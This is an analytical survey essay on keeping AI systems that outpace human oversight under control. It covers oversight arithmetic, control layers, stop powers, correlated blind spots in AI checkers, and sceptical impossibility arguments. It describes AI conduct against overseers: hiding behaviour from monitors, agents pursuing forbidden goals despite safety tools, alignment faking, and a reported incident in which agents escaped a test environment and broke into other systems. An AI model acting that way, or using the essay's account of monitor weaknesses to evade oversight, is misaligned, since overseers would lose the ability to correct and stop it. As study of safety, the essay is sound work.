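# Can AI systems that exceed human oversight be kept under human control? Architectural and institutional safeguards

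## What it means for AI to exceed human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means observing and judging what AI systems do, with or without the power to intervene. The European Union's AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and the risk-management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, all rely on it in some form. Overseers' capacity is the amount of AI activity, at a given speed and difficulty, that they and their tools can judge correctly. AI exceeds human oversight when its activity exceeds that capacity, or when a system hides what it is doing.

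The possibility that AI will exceed human oversight has become a practical one because developers now run AI models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, and because the models help to build their own successors. But people can sometimes control a system they cannot follow. Drivers cannot follow the pulses of a car's fuel injector, for example, but nobody thinks the injector is out of control. Researchers disagree about whether people could also control general AI systems without being able to follow them, as these systems do many kinds of work in settings that nobody has fully described.

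### Oversight and control

Control is the effective power to direct, constrain, correct or stop a system. An airport's register of near-misses gives investigators oversight without control, because they learn what happened after the aircraft have landed. Engineers control a fuel injector without overseeing it as it runs. They set its limits in advance, and the electronics enforce them faster than anyone could watch.

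Laws and standards often blur the terms "control" and "oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) trace this confusion through management research and AI policy, and propose to separate the terms by timing and level. On their account, control happens before or during a system's operation, as part of its engineering or daily running. Oversight either happens afterwards or takes place at the level of management, policy and governance. Control is meant to prevent failures, whereas oversight mostly detects them, corrects them or creates incentives to avoid them in future. Some oversight is also preventive, but it requires some control. Anomaly detection, for instance, can alert a person to odd behaviour before it causes harm, but the alert helps prevent that harm only if the person can act on it.

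The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on what counts as part of the system. An inspector who pulls faulty goods off an automated production line can be seen as overseeing the machine from outside, or as part of a larger system that controls its output. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, but they want the method and its purpose stated either way.

Manheim and Homewood are harsher about the "human in the loop", a person who must give input or approval before an automated process continues. This sometimes works, but if the person has no means of assessing the computation they are approving, it provides only a "veneer of human oversight". Anyone who claims that a system is under meaningful supervision has to show how the human would notice a failure and what they could do about it in the time available.

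### What it takes to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with people and their goals, and considers the machine later. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. Its framework has four conditions and draws on cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. An office thermostat illustrates most of the conditions.

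- Somebody must be able to set goals, and to change or abandon them later. The thermostat does not choose 20°C; the people in the building do, and they can choose again.
- There must be a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to find out what the intervention changed.
- The system needs enough variety of response to deal with whatever disturbs it, a requirement that goes back to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The heater has to cope with a blizzard as well as a mild day. Even a powerful heater will fail if the thermostat reads the temperature once a year.
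- The goals of the parts must agree sufficiently with the goals of the whole. Here the better example is a delivery company, whose drivers have goals of their own. The company can ignore a driver's wish to learn the guitar, but not a driver's indifference to arriving on time.

There is a trade-off between the variety of actions an agent can take and their agreement with what its overseers want. A driver with full discretion can get around a closed road, but can also do many things the company would not want. Similarly, permissions that let an AI agent handle surprises also give it more ways to go wrong.

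Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can detect and respond to. The definition is also broad enough to include an airline chatbot that granted discounts against company policy, so "loss of control" in this sense is already common and often mild. The dispute over advanced AI concerns the narrower and more serious question of whether people keep the power to direct and stop the systems themselves.

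### Speed, volume, difficulty and concealment

Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people who act too slowly can lose control of a fast machine, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before the brakes can help. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its operator. A working off-switch is not enough, because an operator who lacks timely information does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signals arrive about the position of the limbs.

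AI agents can exceed human oversight by taking more actions than people can review. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 100 actions an hour, for a total of 100,000, and has one reviewer who can check 60 an hour. If the reviewer picks actions at random, a single harmful action has a 0.06% chance of being reviewed. Repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch, but the agents would have to commit about 1,155 harmful actions for the reviewer to have a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Checking every action would take 1,667 reviewers for the 1,000 agents.

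The obvious fix is to let software choose what the reviewer reads, but oversight then depends on that software. If a filter flags 1,000 actions an hour, including 90% of the harmful ones, and the reviewer reads 60 of those 1,000, the chance of seeing a given harmful action rises from 0.06% under random selection to 5.4%. However, a harmful action that the filter misses never reaches the reviewer, whereas random selection gave it a 0.06% chance.

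Oversight can also fail because a case is too difficult, so that a reviewer sees a harmful action and does not recognise it as harmful. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software. Engineers can test such changes and sometimes prove properties of them, but watching them in real time achieves little when even the people who maintain the software often cannot tell what a change will do. A second reviewer may catch what the first missed through tiredness, but extra review does not help if none of the reviewers understands the case well enough to judge it.

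Concealment makes the evidence itself misleading. A system might behave well only when it detects a monitor, or give a false account of its reasons. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of evaluations, awareness of monitors and behaviour that adapts to monitors among the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. Manheim and Homewood point out that firms also have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them.

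Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage (how much of the activity overseers examine), detection (how many of the failures in it they notice) and remediation (how many of those they put right). If the reviewer who picks at random examines about 0.06% of actions, recognises half of the harmful ones examined and can undo half of those in time, oversight corrects 0.015% of harmful actions, or about one in 6,700. Higher volume lowers coverage, difficulty and concealment lower detection, and speed lowers remediation. Hiring more reviewers mainly improves coverage.

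Limits set in advance can keep a system under control even when people cannot monitor it. They keep the fuel injector safe because engineers can specify every situation that matters. Drawing on control theory, Manheim and Homewood doubt that this approach carries over to general systems. They think such limits are impossible to design where the context changes or the scope of action is open, at least until research on provably reliable models of the world succeeds. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but they caution against treating oversight or control as even a viable way to reduce the risk from many of the autonomous systems that developers propose.

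### Safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a failure from becoming an irreversible loss of control. The main terms are these.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architectural safeguard | A safeguard inside the AI system, its software environment or its hardware | A hospital infusion pump that cannot deliver more than a set dose |
| Institutional safeguard | A safeguard that consists of rules, organisations or powers, such as audits, licences, shutdown orders or agreed delays | A health inspector's power to close a restaurant |
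| Interruptibility | Authorised people can stop or redirect the system at any point, and the system does not prevent it | The stop button on an escalator |
| Auditability | Outsiders can establish what the system did, why, and whether it meets stated requirements | Receipts and ledgers from which an accountant can reconstruct a year's spending |
| Bounded agency | Limits on the goals, time span, resources, permissions or self-modification open to a system | A company card with a spending limit |
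| Self-improvement | AI contributing to the design or training of more capable versions of itself or its successors | A workshop that uses its lathe to make parts for a more accurate lathe |

The table includes self-improvement because it makes safeguards outdated. A limit that engineers tuned to one system may not fit the next. Even a change in how a system is used can make a safeguard fail. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a self-driving car relies on a passenger who can take the wheel in heavy rain, but that safeguard is lost when the car carries only children.

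Experience with familiar machines also suggests that even safeguards that work have limits. Aircraft autopilots, infusion pumps and caged factory robots all combine fixed limits with continuous human monitoring, but miscommunication, error and alert fatigue (people stop responding to warnings because there are so many) still cause failures. AI safeguards have already failed outright, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

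### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, raised this worry when computers were new, in a lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", which *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* dates to 1951. He told the audience that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

By 1960, Wiener could point to checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He took this as a refutation of the belief that a machine must stay open to human interference because humans made it. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he argued, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed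 for maximum output might go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, any more than a clever slave could.

I. J. Good, a Bletchley Park cryptographer and friend of Turing (CSER, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*), brought self-improvement into the discussion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile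 enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vernor Vinge, *Technological Singularity*). The paper's abstract nonetheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Much of *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is about AI that exceeds human oversight. The title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Bostrom divided the ways of keeping such a system safe into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its builders might confine it to an isolated computer, keep it weak, install tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger, or arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Motivation selection shapes the goals themselves, for instance by giving the system explicit rules or only modest aims, or by having it work out what people would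 want on reflection.

Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement, because a barrier works only as long as the system cannot find a way past it. Motivation selection avoids this problem, but people must specify good motives and then verify that the system has them, and verification fails if the system conceals its motives. Corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown even when resisting would better serve the system's goals, is a form of motivation selection. Much of its value, however, comes from keeping capability limits in force, because an off-switch is of little use against a system that can disable it and has a reason to.

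### Four positions

There are four broad positions on whether people can keep control of AI. Some hold that they can, provided they build safeguards into AI and the organisations around it before they come to depend on it. Others hold that a system more capable than its overseers will eventually find a way around any safeguard they build. A third group expects ordinary institutions such as courts, regulators, insurers and professional standards to be enough, as they have been for earlier technologies. A fourth group holds that developers should hold back more capable systems until overseers have shown that they can supervise them.

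## The view that safeguards built in advance can keep control

People who think that safeguards can keep advanced AI under control usually expect it to fail sometimes. They want people to be able to stop the system and repair the damage when that happens.

1. Good behaviour on average does not guarantee that a system will stop when an authorised person tells it to.
2. Nobody can show that a system with open-ended tasks will always act correctly, so people have to plan for failures that they did not foresee.
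3. People can keep such failures from becoming irreversible if they can stop the system, inspect what it has done and limit what it is able to do.
4. These powers are dependable only if people hold them outside the system, where it cannot alter them.

Safety should therefore rest mainly on these powers, and developers should build them before anyone comes to depend on the system.

### Why good behaviour is not enough

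AI developers mostly pursue safety through alignment, which means training a model to follow human preferences and rules. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, argue that alignment determines only how a system usually behaves. They treat controllability, which is whether the system yields when someone overrides it, as a separate property. A well-trained agent may treat an order to stop as one more preference to weigh against finishing its task. In their tests, agents with added safety tools still pursued forbidden goals in more than half of the high-risk tasks. One could reply that these are failures of alignment and that better training will remove them. Li and colleagues agree that better training helps, but they want a safeguard that still works when training has failed or when people disagree about what the system should do.

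The claim about correctness has some mathematical support. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models a system that proposes changes to itself and a checking program, or gate, that must accept or reject each change in finite time. If proposals can refer to themselves and nothing limits how long they run, no gate can accept exactly the changes that improve the system. The difficulty resembles Turing's halting problem. Roughly, a proposed program can contain a copy of the gate, compute the gate's verdict on itself, and then behave in a way that makes the verdict wrong. Hiding or randomizing the gate does not remove the problem.

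The theorem rules out only a gate that never accepts a bad change and never rejects a good one. A gate that rejects everything lets no bad change through, so a cautious overseer can be safe if it is willing to turn down real improvements. Exhaustive checking also works if there are explicit limits on each evaluation and on the number of proposals, but the guarantee then covers only the score that the gate measures within those limits. Accepted changes can raise that score in every round while the system's true performance falls.

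Even a system that is nearly always right can be dangerous if it acts often enough. Shu and Wei (2026) express this as a formula in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*: if each of N actions has an independent chance p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example together perform 100,000 actions an hour. If each action had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one within ten hours would be 63%. Making every action ten times safer would only delay reaching that 63% chance from ten hours to a hundred.

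### Powers to stop, inspect and limit

Li and colleagues list five properties that a controllable system needs. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and the finance director orders a freeze on payments to one supplier.

- Authority means that the freeze outranks a clerk's request to clear the backlog, and outranks the agent's own plan.
- Interruptibility means that the agent stops in time and does not pay the supplier by another route, such as a different tool or a second agent.
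- Runtime enforceability means that the payment software blocks the transfer even if the agent attempts it.
- Persistence means that the freeze still holds next week, after thousands of other messages, including one in which the supplier tells the agent that the freeze is over.
- Auditability means that a log records the order, the agent's attempts and the software's response, in a form that others can inspect.

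To get these five properties, Li and colleagues would put a control layer between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't act on the outside world directly. The layer would store permissions, monitor the agent's progress, pause or end its work when necessary, and keep the log. Ordinary filters examine one request or reply at a time, so they can miss an agent that accepts a refusal and then looks for another way to the same end. The five properties are a design target, and nobody has yet shown a complete system that meets them. Li and colleagues also admit that such a layer could block useful work, introduce new faults and start arguments over who may override whom. They think these drawbacks are acceptable where agents can do serious harm.

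An international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to guidance with a similar standard for agents. Besides stopping or redirecting an agent, operators should be able to reverse its actions, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Three parties share the work:

- Agent developers build the shutdown and override mechanisms, outside the agent's own reasoning. They also provide milder measures, such as slowing the agent down or isolating it.
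- The organisation that deploys the agent decides what should trigger each measure, in proportion to how serious the problem is.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs reverses its effects where necessary. This may be the deployer, the cloud provider or both.

Reversal is a separate duty because stopping an agent does not reverse a payment it has already made. The guidance covers agents that malfunction or that attackers have compromised or misused. It leaves out the agents that worry sceptics most, which work as their engineers intended but pursue the wrong goals.

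Dividing work among agents or companies can also leave gaps in control. An agent may have passed parts of its task to other agents, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every process that an agent starts or delegates. It also suggests that some automated overseers may need the power to stop agents at machine speed, with a safe procedure for restarting them after a mistaken stop. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping is an institutional practice as well as a technical one. Someone needs the authority to stop the system and must know what evidence would justify it. If a developer, a deployer and a cloud company each control part of the system, stopping one part may leave the activity running elsewhere.

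### Keeping irreversible powers away from AI

Shu and Wei ask which powers an AI system should never have. They measure the weight of a decision-maker, human or machine, by multiplying how often it decides, how much its average decision matters, and in how many places each decision takes effect. They call the product "decision-energy density". They then multiply this density by the share of decisions that take effect without any real chance of reversal from outside, which gives the decision-maker's "control mass". Whoever has the largest control mass is in charge in practice. A system that only gives advice has no control mass, provided that people consider its advice rather than just approve it under time pressure.

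Shu and Wei expect control to drift towards AI because organisations give work to whatever is fast, cheap and good enough, and then rearrange their staff and procedures around it, which makes it the natural choice for the next task too. They propose three boundaries to keep this process from going too far:

- AI has no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing self-propagating code.
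- AI has no direct control over critical physical and financial resources, such as weapons, energy systems, computing clusters and capital accounts, or over the privileged credentials that unlock them.
- AI cannot expand its own permissions, capabilities, connections or number of copies faster than a small rate that outsiders set, unless they approve.

According to the "boundary stabilization theorem", if all three boundaries hold at all times, the control mass of any AI system stays below a ceiling that is lower than the control mass of the most powerful human institution. In the proof, the ban on irreversible decisions caps the impact of AI decisions, the ban on critical resources caps AI's reach, and the limit on self-expansion stops it from growing past those caps. People keep the remaining power because they must authorise anything irreversible.

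The theorem is attractive because it doesn't require the AI to be correct or well-meaning. But it assumes that the boundaries hold, which is most of what sceptics dispute, and the proof also has gaps. Growth at any fixed rate has no ceiling if it continues forever, so the conclusion also requires reviewers who will at some point refuse further growth. The boundaries also don't cap routine, reversible decisions. In arbitrary units, an AI that makes 100,000 unreviewed decisions an hour, each with an impact and reach of 1, has a control mass of 100,000. A board that makes one decision an hour with an impact of 1,000 and a reach of 10 has a control mass of only 10,000, so the AI has more control than the board even when every boundary holds. The proof avoids this by counting only the decisions that matter for sovereignty, but the boundaries already reserve those decisions for people, so the result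 is close to true by definition.

The boundaries are more convincing as a checklist. An auditor can check whether an AI system holds the password to a bank account much more easily than whether it would always use the money well. Shu and Wei themselves expect organisations to gradually weaken the boundaries, through steps that each save money and don't look like transfers of power. A company might let AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk steps, then handle exceptions, and eventually issue its own credentials.

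### Why several layers help, and when they do not

Since any one safeguard may fail, supporters of this view want several, an approach that engineers call defence in depth. If each of three layers misses 10% of failures, and the layers miss independently, all three miss the same failure only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a common cause, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all three layers in 5% of cases, and that they miss independently in the rest. Then 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1%, of failures get through, roughly fifty times as many. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower this only to 5.01%, whereas halving the frequency of the common cause would lower it to 2.6%.

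A single accident has defeated several safeguards before. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a nuclear bomb that had four safety mechanisms and fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and the break-up disabled two more.

For AI, a likely common cause of failure is that the checkers are AI models with similar blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the "right" answer was the majority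 view of 100 people, and people disagree on many of the questions.

Choosing checkers from different companies helps less than one might hope. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if their errors overlap completely. In one of the paper's experiments, which read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another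 way of reading the activity it rose slightly. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Training methods can share weaknesses too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training. The three techniques that are easiest to adopt shared almost all of their weaknesses. Two others complemented each other well: debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies more on argument than on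 experiments.

Most of this evidence concerns layers of the same kind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines the extreme case, where similar models write, defend and test the same software, so a flaw in their shared blind spot can pass through every stage. A spending limit, a power switch and a human auditor have less in common than three language models do. Supporters can therefore accept the findings on AI judges and respond by mixing different kinds of safeguard. That response fails if an AI system is so much more capable than its overseers that it can defeat every kind at once.

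### Could a capability gap defeat every check?

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political institutions presuppose that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Theorists have rarely stated this assumption because it has always been true. To find out what depends on it, Rost considers a hypothetical AI that is far more capable than any human institution and holds limited governing authority. A constitution restricts its powers, people can suspend or dissolve its role, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

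Rost assesses such an AI on six dimensions, after trying each of them on an institution that people already know.

| Dimension | What it asks | Existing example | With a far more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for decisions? | A Wisconsin court allowed a secret risk-scoring program in sentencing, but only with warnings to judges | Structural failure: people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it |
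| Accountability | Can anyone demand explanations and impose penalties? | Legislators question central bankers and can replace them | All its parts weaken together, though technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct the system or shut it down? | Roman dictators served for six months at most | Unsolved, and dependent on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest decisions, so that nobody can interfere with them at will? | Member states, Parliament and courts check the European Commission | Structural failure: the gap itself gives the AI uncontrolled power |
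| Subsidiarity | Does authority stay at the lowest level that can do the job? | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws | Structural failure: better results keep justifying wider powers |
| Resilience | Does the rest of the system survive a failure? | Regulators added layers of supervision after the 2008 financial crisis | Structural failure: everything depends on one AI |

Rost thinks better institutions might repair two of the four structural failures. Independent review could enforce the limits on the AI's mandate, and several AI systems could replace the single one. Rost sees no such repair for legitimacy and non-domination, and calls for new political theory. Nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who cannot understand the reasons for it, or to contest the decisions of something that outperforms everyone who might object.

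The most important claim in the argument for safeguards is that checks which are now independent would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see the inflation figures and dismiss its head, so a weakness in one check does not spread to the others. With a far more capable AI, people would need to understand its reasoning to find it legitimate, evaluate its performance to hold it accountable, and recognise an arbitrary decision to contest it. All of these depend on overseers who can judge the system for themselves. The gap in ability is therefore a common cause of failure, in the terms of the earlier arithmetic, and joint failures become more frequent as the gap widens. If the gap defeated all three layers in half of all cases, slightly more than half of all failures would get through, however many layers people added.

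Supporters of built-in safeguards can answer that they would never give an AI governing authority. Shu and Wei's boundaries forbid much of that authority, and questions about legitimacy and the proper level of government hardly arise for a system that only writes software. The objection about accountability still applies, because auditors of any AI system have to judge what it has done. The objection about non-domination also applies if a system could override people in practice, whatever its formal role. Rost also expects independent checks to weaken together wherever a system's abilities outgrow the tools for interpreting it.

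However, Rost's definition of the gap makes the argument less decisive. Rost calls the gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual checks, so it is partly true by definition that those checks fail beyond this point. It remains an open question whether AI will reach that point, and which safeguards depend on human judgement. A payment limit in a bank's software does not require anyone to understand why an agent tries to exceed it, although someone needs to understand a good deal to decide where to set it.

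Rost also considers the objection that an AI no citizen can understand was bound to fail under a framework taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same framework, so not everything that departs from the democratic ideal fails. The reply is reasonable, but it does little to show that the failing verdict on AI applies to systems without governing authority.

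Rost also suggests that several AI systems with different aims could check one another. This would remove the single point of failure, and AI checkers could keep up with the speed and volume of the work. But research on AI judges gives reason to doubt that the checkers' errors would be independent, and people would still have to decide which AI to believe when two disagreed.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, is more hopeful about institutions but accepts that much of their legitimacy rests on their human origins. Kolt's approach includes designing AI systems to comply with the law and respect the values behind it, so that legal limits also operate inside the system. Over time, people and AI might reshape the law together. This only partly answers Rost, because AI systems would then help write the rules that govern them.

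Supporters' best reply is probably that people can set limits while they still understand the systems well, and that a simple limit may keep working after that understanding is gone. But each new generation of models gives people a reason to revise the limits, and by then the AI itself may be the best available adviser on where to set them.

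## The view that no safeguard can hold a more capable system

Sceptics doubt that a simple limit will survive a system that looks for a way round it, or owners who profit from loosening it, even if they accept that the limit may keep working after people have stopped understanding the system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, makes this case in *Control Inversion* (2025). People build AI as a tool that gives them power, but Aguirre expects it to absorb power from them as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, which is the inversion in the title. On this view a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the winner would not control the result for long, if at all.

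In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), Aguirre separates being safe from being in control. Children can be safe with parents they do not control, and an employee may disagree with a chief executive about everything and still follow orders. Aguirre does not claim that superintelligence must be harmful, but he thinks people could at best be in the children's position, so their survival would probably depend on the system's goals and not on their power over it.

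### What Aguirre means by control

*Control Inversion* lists five requirements for meaningful human control:

- Comprehensibility: people can tell what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: people can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: people can set what it may and may not do.
- Decision override: people can refuse or reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: people can turn it off.

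This is a higher standard than Li and colleagues set for controllable agents, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the agent thinks. A system could obey every order and still fail Aguirre's test because its work was too intricate to follow. The disagreement is therefore partly about the meaning of "control" and partly about fact, because Aguirre also expects the other four powers to weaken as the gap in speed, complexity and depth grows. He gives three arguments for this.

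One argument for this view is that control is adversarial. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to make money and goes to sleep. The agent will look for profit in every way its owner has not ruled out, including illegal or unethical ways that nobody can list in full beforehand. Each limit the owner adds is an obstacle to the agent's goal, and the agent needs to find only one way around it that the owner did not foresee. Aguirre thinks people would lose this contest against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, whatever constraints they started with.

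The argument from incommensurability applies even to a perfectly well-meaning system. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company could be devoted to the fern, but the fern could not understand the company's choices or give it useful instructions.

The remaining argument concerns the people and firms that build AI. Aguirre's earlier essay *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep the Future Human, describes a handful of massive private companies racing each other to build fully general AI. Competition rewards them for handing more decisions to AI, and systems that can copy themselves may spread beyond their makers' control. Aguirre admits that energy and computing costs also favour smaller, more specialised models, but he does not expect cost alone to keep companies from dangerously combining intelligence,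 generality and autonomy.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre illustrates how a well-meaning system could slip out of control by imagining a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. A year at the company feels like about a week to the executive. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks.

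Suppose the company has 1,000 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year. An ordinary chief executive who also works 2,000 hours has one hour for every 1,000 hours of staff work. The slow executive works only 40 hours in that year, so has one hour for every 50,000 hours of staff work.

The executive in this company can lose control without anyone rebelling. A manager with a question can wait 50 hours for an answer that takes the executive an hour, or can make a sensible guess. Over time, staff send shorter summaries and let decisions stand unless the executive objects, and by the time an objection arrives, other people have built on the decision. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, retells the story as one about a well-meaning bureaucracy that bypasses its leader, and calls it "quite persuasive". Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build more capable AI.

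Aguirre tells a similar story about himself in the interview. If he ran a thousand times faster than his overseer and had orders to invent a fusion reactor, he would want to know whether to aim for 10 gigawatts or 100. Waiting ten minutes for the overseer's reply would feel like a week to him, so he thinks he would probably just decide for himself.

Aguirre's analogy explains well why a slow overseer loses track of the details, but it is less convincing about the power to stop or redirect the company. Boards of directors meet only a few times a year and can still dismiss the management, and the company's owners could forbid it to make certain decisions without the executive's signature. Aguirre accepts that a system that has to keep returning for approval runs at human speed, but this puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that skip the approvals. At 50 times human speed, 50 hours of work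 takes one hour. Ten half-hour approvals would raise that to six hours, which is still about eight times faster than a person, but a rival without them would finish in one. For a well-meaning system, then, much of the argument from speed depends on the argument from competition, because the overseer stays in charge if something stops rivals from skipping approvals or if only a few decisions need them.

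A system that reasons more deeply than the people supervising it is harder to control than one that only reasons faster, because an executive who cannot judge a proposal gains nothing from more time to read it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that an organisation that depends on a system may keep the authority to shut it down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

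### Impossible in principle, or only with today's methods?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks control is possible. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they try to solve it, but in *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) found no proof or even rigorous argument that the control problem can be solved. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because he expects developers to face it eventually and to get only one attempt. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake.

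Yampolskiy uses a self-driving car to distinguish four types of control. A passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger wherever it thinks best without waiting for a command. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises Yampolskiy's argument that explicit control is unsafe because the system takes orders literally, and that full delegation leaves people with no control.

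The argument is weakest in the middle of this range. A commenter on *limits to the controllability of agi*, a post that argues the same way, objected that the post considers two extremes and dismisses everything between them as a trade-off that guarantees neither control nor safety. The objection seems right. A car that pulls over at the first safe place is under its passenger's control in any ordinary sense. Yampolskiy can answer that nobody can guarantee the car will always do so, but he would be asking for a certainty that no machine provides.

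Yampolskiy's focus on the worst case has a similar limitation. A method that controlled the most dangerous system would presumably control milder ones too, but milder systems might be controllable even if no such method exists. Yampolskiy himself says that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more pessimistic about what will happen but less pessimistic about what is possible in theory. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone, because training produces systems whose goals nobody chose or can reliably read. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky distinguishes between "impossible" as mathematically proven from stated axioms and "impossible"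 as "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky means the second, whereas Yampolskiy is trying to establish the first. Yudkowsky has also warned that calling friendly AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to have little time to practise on systems of roughly human ability. *The Problem*, an essay setting out their camp's case, predicts that weak AIs will mix subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. This is one reason they want to halt development and have little hope for better safeguards.

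### The proof that no perfect harm-checker exists

The best-known attempt at a mathematical proof comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer program can answer. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a harm-checker that always finishes and correctly determines whether running a given program on a given input would harm people, and the proof shows that nobody can write one that works for every program and input.

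1. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program T and input I, whether T will eventually finish or run forever. The proof relies on self-reference, as does the result about gates in the previous section.
2. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker does exist.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then performs an action that harms people.
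4. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T finishes, and does no harm if T runs forever.
5. Ask the harm-checker about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes.
6. This works for every T and I, so the harm-checker would do what Turing proved no program can do. It therefore cannot exist.

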